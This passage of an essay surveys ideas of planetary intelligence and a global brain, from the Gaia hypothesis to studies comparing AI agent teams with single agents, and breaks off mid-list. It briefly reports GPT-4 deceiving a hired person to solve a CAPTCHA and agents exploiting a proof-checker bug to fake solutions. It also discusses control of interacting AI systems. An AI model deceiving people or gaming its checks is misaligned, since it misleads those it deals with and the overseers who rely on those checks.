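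McDougal bases his argument on four earlier "upgrades" in the complexity of life: simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains, and centralised states. He argues that each followed the same cycle. Successful units expand by preying on others until prey runs short, and then they start to cooperate. The resulting collectives are unwieldy, so those that develop a central system for processing information do best. On this view, environmental damage and AI are two halves of a fifth cycle, with shortage pushing people to cooperate and AI providing the coordination. A planetary brain would use a great deal of energy, as all brains do, but it might make up for this by finding new sources of energy and managing waste heat.

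McDougal's precedents are much better evidence that the planet could become coordinated than that it could become conscious. He expects it to become conscious, but of his four upgrades, only animals with brains clearly became conscious. The state, the most recent upgrade, can tax, plan and fight wars without any experience of its own. His list also leaves out the collectives that ran short of resources and collapsed. McDougal says he can't even call the outcome statistically probable, but he thinks the idea is worth pursuing because the alternatives may be worse.

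The British scientist James Lovelock expected many minds rather than one. In his book *Novacene* (2019), superintelligent electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, think so much faster than people that they may regard us as we regard plants. Lovelock thought they would still protect life, because they would need it to keep the planet from overheating, and that they might keep people as pets. But the need to prevent overheating is a much stronger reason to protect forests and plankton than to protect people, who are the main cause of the current warming.

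### Does the climate know anything?

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis had earlier proposed, in the Gaia hypothesis of the 1970s, that life helps to keep the Earth fit for life. The hypothesis raises a hard question for the idea of planetary intelligence. If the climate has feedbacks that correct disturbances, are they a form of knowledge?

Feedback alone can't make the Earth intelligent, because lifeless systems that nobody considers intelligent have it too. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, cites the natural nuclear reactor at Oklo in Gabon as an example of feedback without life. Groundwater kept a chain reaction going in the uranium ore there, the heat drove the water off, and the reaction slowed until the water returned.

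Frank, Grinspoon and Walker would answer that nothing at Oklo used the changes as a signal. Oxygen can build up on a dead planet too, but only living things respond to it as a signal. This distinction is fair for a single bacterium that swims toward oxygen, but harder to apply to the biosphere, because billions of organisms could each respond to their own surroundings and stabilise the air by accident.

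In *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026) used the free energy principle to try to show that the Earth as a whole infers something. This theory holds that anything that keeps itself intact behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. Their simulated Earth has four main variables. The amount of living matter stands in for a brain, surface temperature for a sense organ, carbon dioxide for a muscle, and the sunlight that the Earth absorbs for the outside world. They ran the model 100 times, each time for 200,000 simulated years.

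Living matter tracked the absorbed sunlight closely, with a correlation of 0.88. When Rubin and colleagues raised the temperature to 47°C, it returned to normal in about 750 years. When they replaced living matter with a randomly varying quantity unconnected to the climate, the correlation disappeared.

However, the tracking has a simpler explanation. In the model, temperature affects both how well life grows and, because ice reflects light, how much sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the two tend to vary together. When Rubin and colleagues removed life's influence on carbon dioxide but let life keep responding to temperature, the correlation was still 0.74. They don't count this as the same kind of inference, because the fitted relation between life and sunlight changed direction, but it suggests that much of the tracking doesn't require life to regulate anything. In a more detailed version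 of the model with separate high and low latitudes, the correlations in the most balanced run fell to 0.41 and 0.15.

*The Markov blankets of life*, which also uses the free energy principle, sets a stricter standard, under which a living system has a model that extends over time and uses it to choose among options. Two pendulum clocks don't meet this standard, because they can synchronise simply by shaking each other. The simulated biosphere is more like the clocks, since its growth depends on the current temperature and not on a predicted one. Climate scientists do forecast temperatures and compare options, and Walker describes awareness of climate change as the Earth modelling its own possible futures. In that limited sense the Earth knows something about its climate, but only through the knowledge of some of its inhabitants.

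### A population of one

The oldest objection to Gaia is that planets don't evolve. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) explains that natural selection can produce good regulators only from a population whose members differ. The Earth, like Heylighen's world society, has no offspring and no known rivals. Selection among organisms wouldn't make the planet a good regulator either, because a microbe that used energy to keep the air good for everyone would lose out to a neighbour that didn't. Any benefit to the planet is therefore probably a by-product, as when earthworms burrow for their own purposes and improve the soil for plants.

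Lovelock and his colleague Andrew Watson defended Gaia with a model called Daisyworld. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool theirs. White daisies spread when the planet gets too hot, which cools it, and black daisies spread when it gets too cold, which warms it. The planet's temperature stays steady as its sun brightens, without foresight or selection among planets. But as Boyle notes, the model's assumptions guarantee that the daisies that benefit from the wrong temperature also correct it. Real organisms can just as easily make a disturbance worse.

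The biologist Ford Doolittle, who made the Darwinian objection in 1981, has since become the leading defender of a Darwinian Gaia. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he argues that selection can work through survival alone. For example, everything now alive descends from one ancestral cell that must once have had competitors, and its line may have outlasted theirs because its members could eat one another and exchange genes. He also argues that selection can act on processes, such as a chemical cycle that persists while different microbes take over its steps.

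Hermida and Okasha accept that things that never reproduce can undergo selection if there are several of them. But the rival lines died out very early, before most of the features Gaia is supposed to explain had appeared. Chemical cycles are hard to count, and it is often unclear whether two of them compete or cooperate. When Doolittle combines all the cycles into one biosphere, the population is again one, which is too few for selection.

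The Earth system scientist Tim Lenton and colleagues propose a different mechanism, sequential selection. An unstable arrangement of life and climate collapses, another forms from the survivors, and this continues until one lasts. Hermida and Okasha respond with a comparison from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A class may be good at music because every child had lessons, or because the school admitted only musical children. Natural selection works like selective admission, whereas sequential selection is like one pupil changing over time. They accept that such a process could happen but deny that it is Darwinian. They add that with only one biosphere, nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its stabilising features or by luck, just as one toss can't show that a coin is biased.

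Luck may explain much of why the Earth has stayed habitable. Boyle reports the critic Toby Tyrrell's argument that the Earth has not reliably regulated its temperature, since ice has covered nearly the whole planet more than once. Life's survival is weak evidence of such regulation, because nobody would be here to discuss it if life had died out. Boyle replies that this does not explain how the Earth differs from planets where conditions did not last.

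The objection is strongest against the second stage of planetary intelligence, in which a mature biosphere supposedly regulates the planet before anyone understands it. It is weaker against the mature technosphere, because people can design a regulator, as they did for CFCs, without relying on selection among planets. Free riders remain a problem, since a country or company can keep polluting while others pay to stop. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

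## The argument that people are becoming parts of an AI global brain

A planetary mind might not need natural selection or a treaty. Companies could put one together without meaning to, by connecting their AI services to one another and to billions of customers. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks this may already have happened. (LLMs, or large language models, are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

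1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". It is then either a superintelligence or a "savant", which far outdoes people in some ways and has serious faults in others.
2. One or more hyperintelligent systems form a global brain. They have an integrated presence across the world's internet, they adapt, and they include or work with the leading apps and search engines.
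3. People who connect to this system become two-way nodes in it, which means that they both send it information and respond to what comes back.
4. If all of that holds, these people are part of a global brain.

Schneider's global brain is smaller than Heylighen's, which included everyone on Earth and all their machines. Hers is an AI system with people connected to it, such as a future version of Google, and several could exist at once. She doesn't claim that any of them would be conscious.

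She is confident that hyperintelligent AI exists and that many people are already two-way nodes. She can't tell whether a global brain exists yet, but when she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected one within five to ten years. She gives no separate argument for the last premise, although most of the argument's difficulty is in that premise.

### Are today's chatbots hyperintelligent?

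AI researchers often expect progress to run from narrow programs through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match a normal person in every area, to superintelligence. Schneider thinks AI will skip AGI. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can, but it may make up some of the facts. Its makers will try to stop it from making things up, but they have no reason to slow down its writing, so it will never have a human mixture of abilities. She calls such a system a savant. Her examples come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the superhuman abilities of later models are stronger.

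This may count too many systems as hyperintelligent. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) also uses the word "savant", for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains, a definition that includes pocket calculators. Schneider clearly means something more capable. She contrasts the "calculator-like" intelligence of chess programs with that of chatbots, which can combine text, images and speech on almost any subject. If her definition required that breadth, it would exclude calculators and the premise would still be true.

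In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) mostly agree with Schneider. They question the word "savant", which has a history as a stereotype of autistic people, and suggest "strange intelligence" instead. They also reject the idea of placing all minds on one scale. People are good at learning languages and very bad at sensing electric fields in water, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each ability should count. If they are right, "AI keeps getting smarter" has no single meaning, and there is no definite point at which a system becomes hyperintelligent.

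This barely weakens Schneider's argument. She only needs AI that is much better than people at the work a global network requires, such as matching millions of questions to millions of documents, and that AI exists. But the premise also gives her conclusion little support. An ant colony can choose a good nest without any clever ants, and a building full of brilliant chatbots that never exchanged a message would not be a brain.

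### Is Google a global brain?

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the late 1990s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the same point about organisation. He compared a web full of clever programs to pieces of cortex wired together at random, which nobody would expect to think. Schneider's working definition of a global brain has five conditions, and her main example, the services of Google and its parent company Alphabet, easily meets most of them.

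| A global brain must | Google's services |
|---|---|
| be a complex adaptive system | doubtful for the services alone |
| draw on a large amount of internet content | yes |
| have many of a human brain's abilities, such as memory, prediction and face recognition | largely |
| include nodes, such as data centres, sensors and users | yes |
| either set its own goals or be under an organisation's control | yes, the company controls them |

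A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that learn from experience and respond to one another, so that the whole can reorganise itself without central control. Economies and flocks of birds are examples. Such a system shows weak emergence, which Schneider, following David Chalmers, defines as behaviour that arises from the parts but is unexpected given the rules they follow. A traffic jam, for example, can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This emergence is weak because someone who knew enough about the drivers could have predicted it. Schneider's argument doesn't depend on strong emergence, in which even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to predict the behaviour of the whole.

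Google's search, email, maps and documents share data and AI models, and adjust to one another as people use them. According to Schneider, Google handles about 92 per cent of searches, and an employee whose office edits in Google Docs can't really refuse to use it. But she also says that centralised goals and decisions guide the integration of these services, and a system that managers plan centrally is not much like a flock.

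The description fits better if it includes people outside the company. Website owners rewrite their pages to rank higher in search results, Google changes its ranking formula in response, and the owners rewrite their pages again, without anyone planning the outcome. But if the system adapts largely because of the people in it, Schneider can't establish that a global brain exists before asking whether people have become part of it.

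The last condition in the table excludes almost nothing, because nearly any large system is either autonomous or "leashed in". Schneider calls a global brain autonomous if it sets and pursues its own goals, perhaps against its owner's wishes, and leashed in if an organisation controls it. A leashed-in global brain solves problems for its owner and is no more an agent than a railway network is. An autonomous one would be an agent, at least in the AI safety sense of a system that can act without continuous human oversight. If Alphabet already has a global brain, it is probably leashed in, and saying that it exists means little more than that Alphabet runs a very large set of connected services.

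Schneider's own reason for doubt is secrecy. Governments may run what she calls shadow megasystems, which combine data from public services with their own sensors and supercomputers, and outsiders can't know how capable these are. That is a fair reason not to rule out a global brain, but it also makes her forecast hard to check. If secrecy prevents an answer now, it probably still will in 2035.

### A day with a phone assistant

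Schneider considers several ways people might join a global brain, including brain implants. She thinks implants may never spread beyond medicine, but that a phone is enough for someone to join. She distinguishes a U-node, which only sends information, as a camera on a beach does, from a d-node (a dynamical node), which also receives information and responds to it.

Suppose a nurse called Ana uses her phone's assistant for a day. While she sleeps, the phone sends out its location but receives nothing that affects her, so for the moment she is at most a U-node. At seven the assistant warns her of a traffic jam, and she takes another road. Her speed on that road changes the advice other drivers get, which makes her a d-node. At lunch the assistant suggests three cafés, and her choice alters the next day's suggestions. In the afternoon it drafts a message to her landlord. She softens a sentence,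 and the company may keep her edit to train a later model. In the evening a short video about a burglary holds her attention, so the app shows her several more, and by bedtime she is sure that burglary is rising in her town.

The videos would trouble Schneider more than anything else in the day. She argues that a rapid stream of emotional material encourages people to learn by association, which competes with the brain networks they use to weigh evidence. It strengthens what they already believe and makes them overestimate how often frightening things happen.

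Schneider's premise about nodes is therefore true, but two-way feedback is very common. Ana also has it with her patients, her landlord and her dog. The assistant changed where she ate and the videos changed what she believes about her town, yet both make her a d-node in the same sense. Schneider mentions a more striking case, in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The person did part of GPT-4's work without knowing it was an AI.

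### Using a system and being part of it

Ana is a customer of the network. Schneider argues that she is also a part of it by calling her a "node", defined as something that supplies sensory input to the hyperintelligence or computes a function for it. If this definition makes a node a working part, then calling Ana a node assumes the conclusion. If a node is anything that exchanges information with the system, then Ana is one, but Schneider still has to explain why this makes her a part.

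Philosophers have disputed the same step when it is used to argue that tools become parts of people's minds. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. Their critic Brie Gertler divides the argument into a part about processing and a more contentious part about beliefs. According to the first part, a calculator may belong to someone's system of thought if they always carry it and use it all the time. The second part uses the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook, and Inga, who has a normal memory. Both want to visit a museum on 53rd Street, and Inga remembers the address while Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

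Andy Clark later gave three rough conditions for this sort of extension. The resource must be reliably available and regularly used, the person must trust it more or less automatically, and it must be easy to consult. Ana's map meets all three, so if Clark is right, her phone is arguably part of her mind.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa answered Clark with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They were arguing that coupling is not constitution, meaning that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it, just as the wind is not part of the sailor who responds to it all day. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either, and belongs to a thinking system only because of how it connects to the rest. This answers the joke well, but it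 doesn't settle how close the connection has to be.

Schneider leaves the dispute open. She feels that merely using a laptop doesn't extend a person's mind, because the link is too loose, but she thinks an implant could. Clark had imagined a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after brain damage and regains it through a chip. Schneider agrees that the chip would be part of Diva's thinking, and adds that such a device might work just as well outside the head, over a wireless link. She says her global brain argument doesn't depend on any of this, because a person can be a d-node without having an extended mind.

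That is true, but the objection about coupling applies to her argument too. She requires rich integration for a laptop to count as part of a person, but only a feedback loop for a person to count as part of a network. Her best defence is probably that being part of a mind takes more than being part of a complex adaptive system. A bird belongs to a flock just by responding to its neighbours. By that standard Ana belongs to the network, just as she belongs to the housing market, so the conclusion is correct but much less dramatic than it sounds.

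Schneider describes a loss of freedom, which she calls dissolvence, that could mark a deeper kind of membership. When single cells evolved into bodies, they lost the freedom to live alone, while the body gained abilities that no cell had. Ana has lost little freedom so far, since she could go a week without her phone and the only trouble would be getting lost a few times. But if her hospital ran its rotas and patient notes on the same company's services, she could leave the network only by changing jobs.

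### Networks that no one owns

The classic control problem in AI concerns a single superintelligent system that outwits the people who built it. Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian have described another, the megasystem control problem, which arises when rival organisations build AI services separately and for competing purposes. When these services interact, they may form alliances, fight one another or produce combined behaviour that none of their owners wanted. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage, and Microsoft could correct it because it ran the chatbot. Nobody has that power over ten companies' chatbots interacting with one another. Schneider compares examining them one at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

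Her main evidence is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI saw teams of AI players hoard objects to gain an advantage. This is weak support, because one developer built all the players and trained them in the same game. Two booksellers on Amazon provided a better example in 2011. One seller's program priced a book slightly below the rival's copy, while the rival's program priced its copy about 27 per cent above the first. The programs kept reacting to each other until a textbook about flies cost more than $23 million. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, but neither owner wanted the result. One seller could fix the problem by resetting a price. AI services that interact quickly, and in ways that are less visible than a price, could do more harm before anyone noticed.

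Schneider told the writer Eric Markowitz that people are much more likely to lose control of a megasystem than of one AI acting alone, but she gave no estimate for either. There is a reason for caution in her own paper, where she complains that Google makes it inconvenient to combine its services with a competitor's. Such barriers keep rival systems apart, even as they tie one company's services together. Experiments are needed to find out how much more AI systems can do when connected than they can separately.

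She also thinks that nobody may be able to tell where one of these networks begins and ends, which she calls the network identification problem. When Ana picks a café, the app might pass her choice to the maker of her phone, an advertising firm and a company that trains AI models. The app would then belong to several networks at once, and some of them may have members that even specialists don't know about. Ana therefore can't know how many global brains she is part of, or judge how far to trust the information she gets from them.

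Secrecy is part of why it is hard to tell where one network ends and another begins, and disclosure laws could help. But the networks would still overlap even if every company published everything. The overlap doesn't prove that the networks are unreal, since nobody can say exactly where London ends either, but it is a problem for the idea that such a network acts as one agent. Wheeler's ant colony resists merging with its neighbours, so an observer can see where it stops and what it defends. Networks that share apps, users and data have no such clear edge, and a regulator who wanted to shut down a harmful one might not know what to switch off.

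### Surveillance, and the hope of a sane network

Schneider fears that people will lose some control over their lives well before any global brain becomes autonomous. A chatbot that someone treats as a friend can learn what persuades them, and the company behind it can collect what they say. She compares users to a frog in slowly heating water, though she admits that real frogs jump out. In the interview with Markowitz, she adds that chatbots may nudge millions of people toward the same few ideas while each person feels original.

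A state could use the same network to watch everyone, and people who knew this would adjust their behavior. Schneider accepts that its sensors could also warn of epidemics and natural disasters, so she doesn't think a global brain is bad in itself. But she suspects George Orwell may have been closer to the truth than Wells.

The hopeful view still has supporters, and Undark's *Book Review* (2026) covers a new book arguing for an AI-powered global brain. Goertzel was one of the view's most enthusiastic supporters. He expected the web to become a mind, at first a separate being that people would talk to through their computers, and later one that absorbed them. He hoped people would eventually be physically connected to it, but he saw that this wasn't strictly necessary, because a web mind could influence people by shaping the computer environments where they spent their time. This is very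 close to Schneider's account of d-nodes, but Goertzel was "incredibly excited" about the prospect.

Goertzel's plan relied on computers that belonged to many different people. No single computer of the time could support human-level intelligence, and purpose-built machines went out of date too fast. He calculated that a machine begun in 1996 with 100,000 of the best chips, if it took three years to build, would match only 25,000 of the best chips available when it was finished. The web's computers together had enough power, and their owners kept replacing them. AI companies have since taken the route he advised against and filled their own data centres with chips. A few firms can own a mind built that way, so Schneider's worries about owners are more relevant to it than to Goertzel's design.

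Goertzel took part in a debate about whether a global brain would be sane. Peter Russell had compared humanity to a cancer that was destroying its host, and feared that the global brain would inherit this fault. Goertzel answered that a network is sane if its parts understand one another, and that engineers could repair any insanity while the network was running. The megasystem control problem is a strong objection to the claim about repair, since the engineers work for rival companies and can each repair only their own part. Goertzel partly foresaw this problem, as his biggest worry was that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest.

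Another participant, Paulo Garrido, argued that if society became an organism that reduced people's freedom, they should kill it. Goertzel conceded that his optimism might hide some tough questions, but he thought the global brain would be irresistible whatever its faults. Like Heylighen's "inescapable", this is a prediction rather than a reason to welcome the outcome.

Goertzel sounded less sure by 2011, when he interviewed Heylighen in an exchange published online by IEET, a technology ethics institute. Heylighen said that people would have as much freedom as they wanted, because a global brain would offer a ranked list of options, as a search engine does. Anyone could read further down the list or ask for the reasons behind it. Goertzel replied that Google keeps its ranking formula secret. He also suspected that people influenced by a well-organised mind would feel just as free but be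 less free, and that a global brain might leave freedom to the few who wanted it while teaching nearly everyone else not to want it. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle. When Goertzel suggested that ordinary people should be able to watch the companies and governments that watch them, Heylighen called it a step in a good direction but said he hadn't thought it through.

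## Whether connected AI systems become more than their parts

Schneider's worry about networks that no one owns assumes that AI systems can do things together that they can't do separately. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly with small teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a search engine, and work through a task in many steps without a person's help. Some teams have done very well, but a single agent competes strongly with them when given the same amount of computation.

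### A company, a patchwork and a city

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, discusses four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which here means a system more capable than a large human organisation. Developers could build bigger models, find a new kind of algorithm, have AI improve itself, or connect many AGIs into a group.

Connecting AI systems matters most if individual models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion in ten years, more than the number of people alive. Even if no copy were cleverer than a person, the company would have an enormous staff, which might also be easier to manage than a human one. A human chief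 executive needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive perhaps could, and the employees might all be copies of it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a company could have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members, which would make it a single agent as well as a good problem-solver.

The same report lists seven possible obstacles to superintelligence. Five are fairly general: a shortage of training data, rising costs, the limits of neural networks, research problems that get harder, and deliberate slowdowns. The sixth is that models trained on human writing may be unable to form new concepts. A model that had read only texts from before Newton would probably never come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think large groups might go far beyond human level anyway, but a million copies of the pre-Newtonian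 model would all lack the same concepts. The seventh is that nobody knows how to score superhuman work quickly and reliably, and groups of agents have proved good at finding loopholes in automatic scoring.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. They call this network a "patchwork" and give the example of agents producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and the agent that assigned the work combines the results. They expect the market to produce many such specialists, because using the most powerful model for every small job would waste money.

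A patchwork could become generally intelligent suddenly, for instance if someone released better software for dividing up tasks. The change might also go unnoticed, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, across a wide range of subjects. People could be members too, if the network set the goals and gave them narrow jobs, as GPT-4 did with the CAPTCHA. But the financial example is not very strong evidence. Its agents differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could write the report alone.

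Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, yet the accounting system did things that no scribe could. They expect AI to develop in the same way, as a growing society of people and machines that resembles a city. They support this kind of collective intelligence on a planetary scale but reject the idea of a single planetary mind or agent.

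Their most interesting evidence is an earlier finding by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce text that reads like an argument among people with different views. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models produced more of this kind of text, and encouraging it improved their reasoning. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it does little to support connecting many systems, because each argument took place within a single model.

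### Teams against single agents

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested one agent against four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, and tried to give each the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In a centralised team, one agent handed out the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents talked directly to one another. A hybrid team had a central agent, but its members also talked directly to one another. The table shows the success rates of the single agent and the best kind of team on each kind of task.

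| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

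The table overstates how well teams did, because it shows only the best of the four kinds of team, chosen after the results were known. The worst result was a 70 per cent drop, for independent teams in the crafting game. Averaged over all the tasks and all four kinds, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent.

Records of the agents' work explain much of the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, all without waiting for the others. In the crafting game, a single agent that needed a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to one another used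 up a budget they needed for thinking. A task's difficulty mattered less than whether it could be split into independent parts.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how mistakes spread. By their measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and centralised teams, where one agent checked the work, amplified them 4.4 times. But once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as how many extra turns they took, error amplification no longer predicted success. It may be more a symptom of badly organised teams than a cause of their failures.

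One proposed rule of thumb is that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind this rule disappears under a stricter correction for related results. They tested the rule in about 7,950 customer service conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy.

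The teams did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Over the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, their success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, and when it did, it used 5.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write).

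Yang and Shi admit that this team had a serious design flaw. The planning agent couldn't see which tools the database agent had, and when told to change records, the database agent did exactly as instructed only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so their result partly reflects the flaws of this particular team. A single agent can't have this kind of fault, though, because it can always see its own tools.

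All these agents ran on models weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may cooperate better. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found the benefit of a team shrinks as the underlying model improves.

### Discussion or just more guesses

A team also gets more chances to be right than a single agent that answers once. The fair way to test whether discussion helps is to compare the team with one model that answers the same question several times, and take that model's most common answer. Computer scientists call this method self-consistency. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Teams averaged 4.2 percentage points lower accuracy than a single model that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer, 53 became ties or losses when the team was compared with the single model's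 most common answer instead.

In one of the nine studies, five agents debated questions, across 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and the debating teams scored 71.5 per cent. A simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', scored higher than debate, at 74.7 per cent.

Five votes is actually a small budget by comparison, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate costs as many tokens as this number of single answers:

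KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r equal to a half, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 20 answers.

Simple algebra shows how discussion can make an accurate group less accurate. Suppose that in each round a fraction a of the agents who are wrong become right, and a fraction b of those who are right become wrong. The group's accuracy then moves toward a / (a + b), wherever it started. If a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent, accuracy moves toward two thirds. A group that starts at 50 per cent improves to 55 per cent after one round, while one that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76 per cent. The formula leaves out the fact that real agents are probably more easily swayed by a large majority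 than by a small one, but it does explain why debate might help weak models and hurt strong ones.

Even in principle, agents can gain information about the answer from discussion only if they start with different evidence. Otherwise, each message comes from evidence that the listener already has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this, but notes that discussion may still help agents make better use of the evidence. People, for example, sometimes notice a mistake while explaining their reasoning to somebody else.

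Even that may not be enough. When he split the evidence among agents, who then had to share it, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found a similar weakness in self-organising teams, which failed to match their best member even when they were told who the expert was, with losses of up to 41.1 per cent on machine-learning tests. The agents could mostly work out whom to trust, but they didn't make good use of what that member knew.

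Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, report that teams designed automatically by software did worse than one model answering repeatedly, while costing up to ten times as much. Teams designed by human experts performed better than the automatic ones and cost less. This is a particular problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a general intelligence that comes together spontaneously, and so far the better teams have been planned by people.

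### Large populations

Teams of three or five agents may be too small to show what a planetary network would do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers a much bigger sample. Its agents post, comment, vote and join groups on particular subjects, as people do on Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from its first eight months for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

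Much of the agents' activity on Moltbook looked human. A few posts attracted enormous attention while most got very little. Interest faded at about the same rate as on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post drawing new comments roughly a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. But on Reddit, a discussion that is ten times as long gets about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it got about six times as many.

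These patterns are real, but they don't amount to collective thought. Human social networks such as Reddit produce them too, and we don't conclude that those networks have minds. The conversations were also shallow. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically contained only three replies, so most agents were responding to the original post rather than developing one another's ideas. Moltbook also set no shared task, so we can't tell from its records whether the agents could together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

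Moltbook was also a smaller society than its more than 1.5 million registered accounts suggested. De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 185,000 ever posted or commented, and the security firm Wiz traced the registered accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Weekly activity peaked at around 124,000 agents soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Unlike ants, which keep their colony going because they need it, most of these agents apparently had no reason to return.

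Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it to "solve" their own problems. But some agents publicly exposed the cheating, tried to warn the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The group was very good at passing on a discovery, but it was not a single agent, because its members ended up in open conflict about what they should be doing.

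In September 2026, Anthropic used far more agents than the usual experiments do and gave them a common goal of finding new biology. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or more than two years for one agent running continuously. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

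The novelty of Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

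If people chose where to look, they deserve some of the credit for the discovery. But even if Anthropic is right on every point, the search would be weak evidence for a larger mind. A database is easy to divide, so 950 agents could each search a part of it without communicating until one found something.

### A whole or a crowd

One way to tell an integrated whole from many workers in parallel is to cut the connections and see what is lost. Kim and colleagues' independent teams allow this comparison because their members never talked. These teams succeeded 17 per cent of the time in the crafting game, against 34.6 per cent for the best of the connected teams, and they also did worse at fixing software. The connections therefore helped on both tasks, but a single agent did better still. A single agent is the most tightly connected arrangement there is, since everything it learns is immediately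 available to the rest of its reasoning.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a more exact test. They divide the information that the parts of a system carry into three kinds:

- Redundant information is available from more than one part, as when two clocks show the same time.
- Unique information comes from one part alone.
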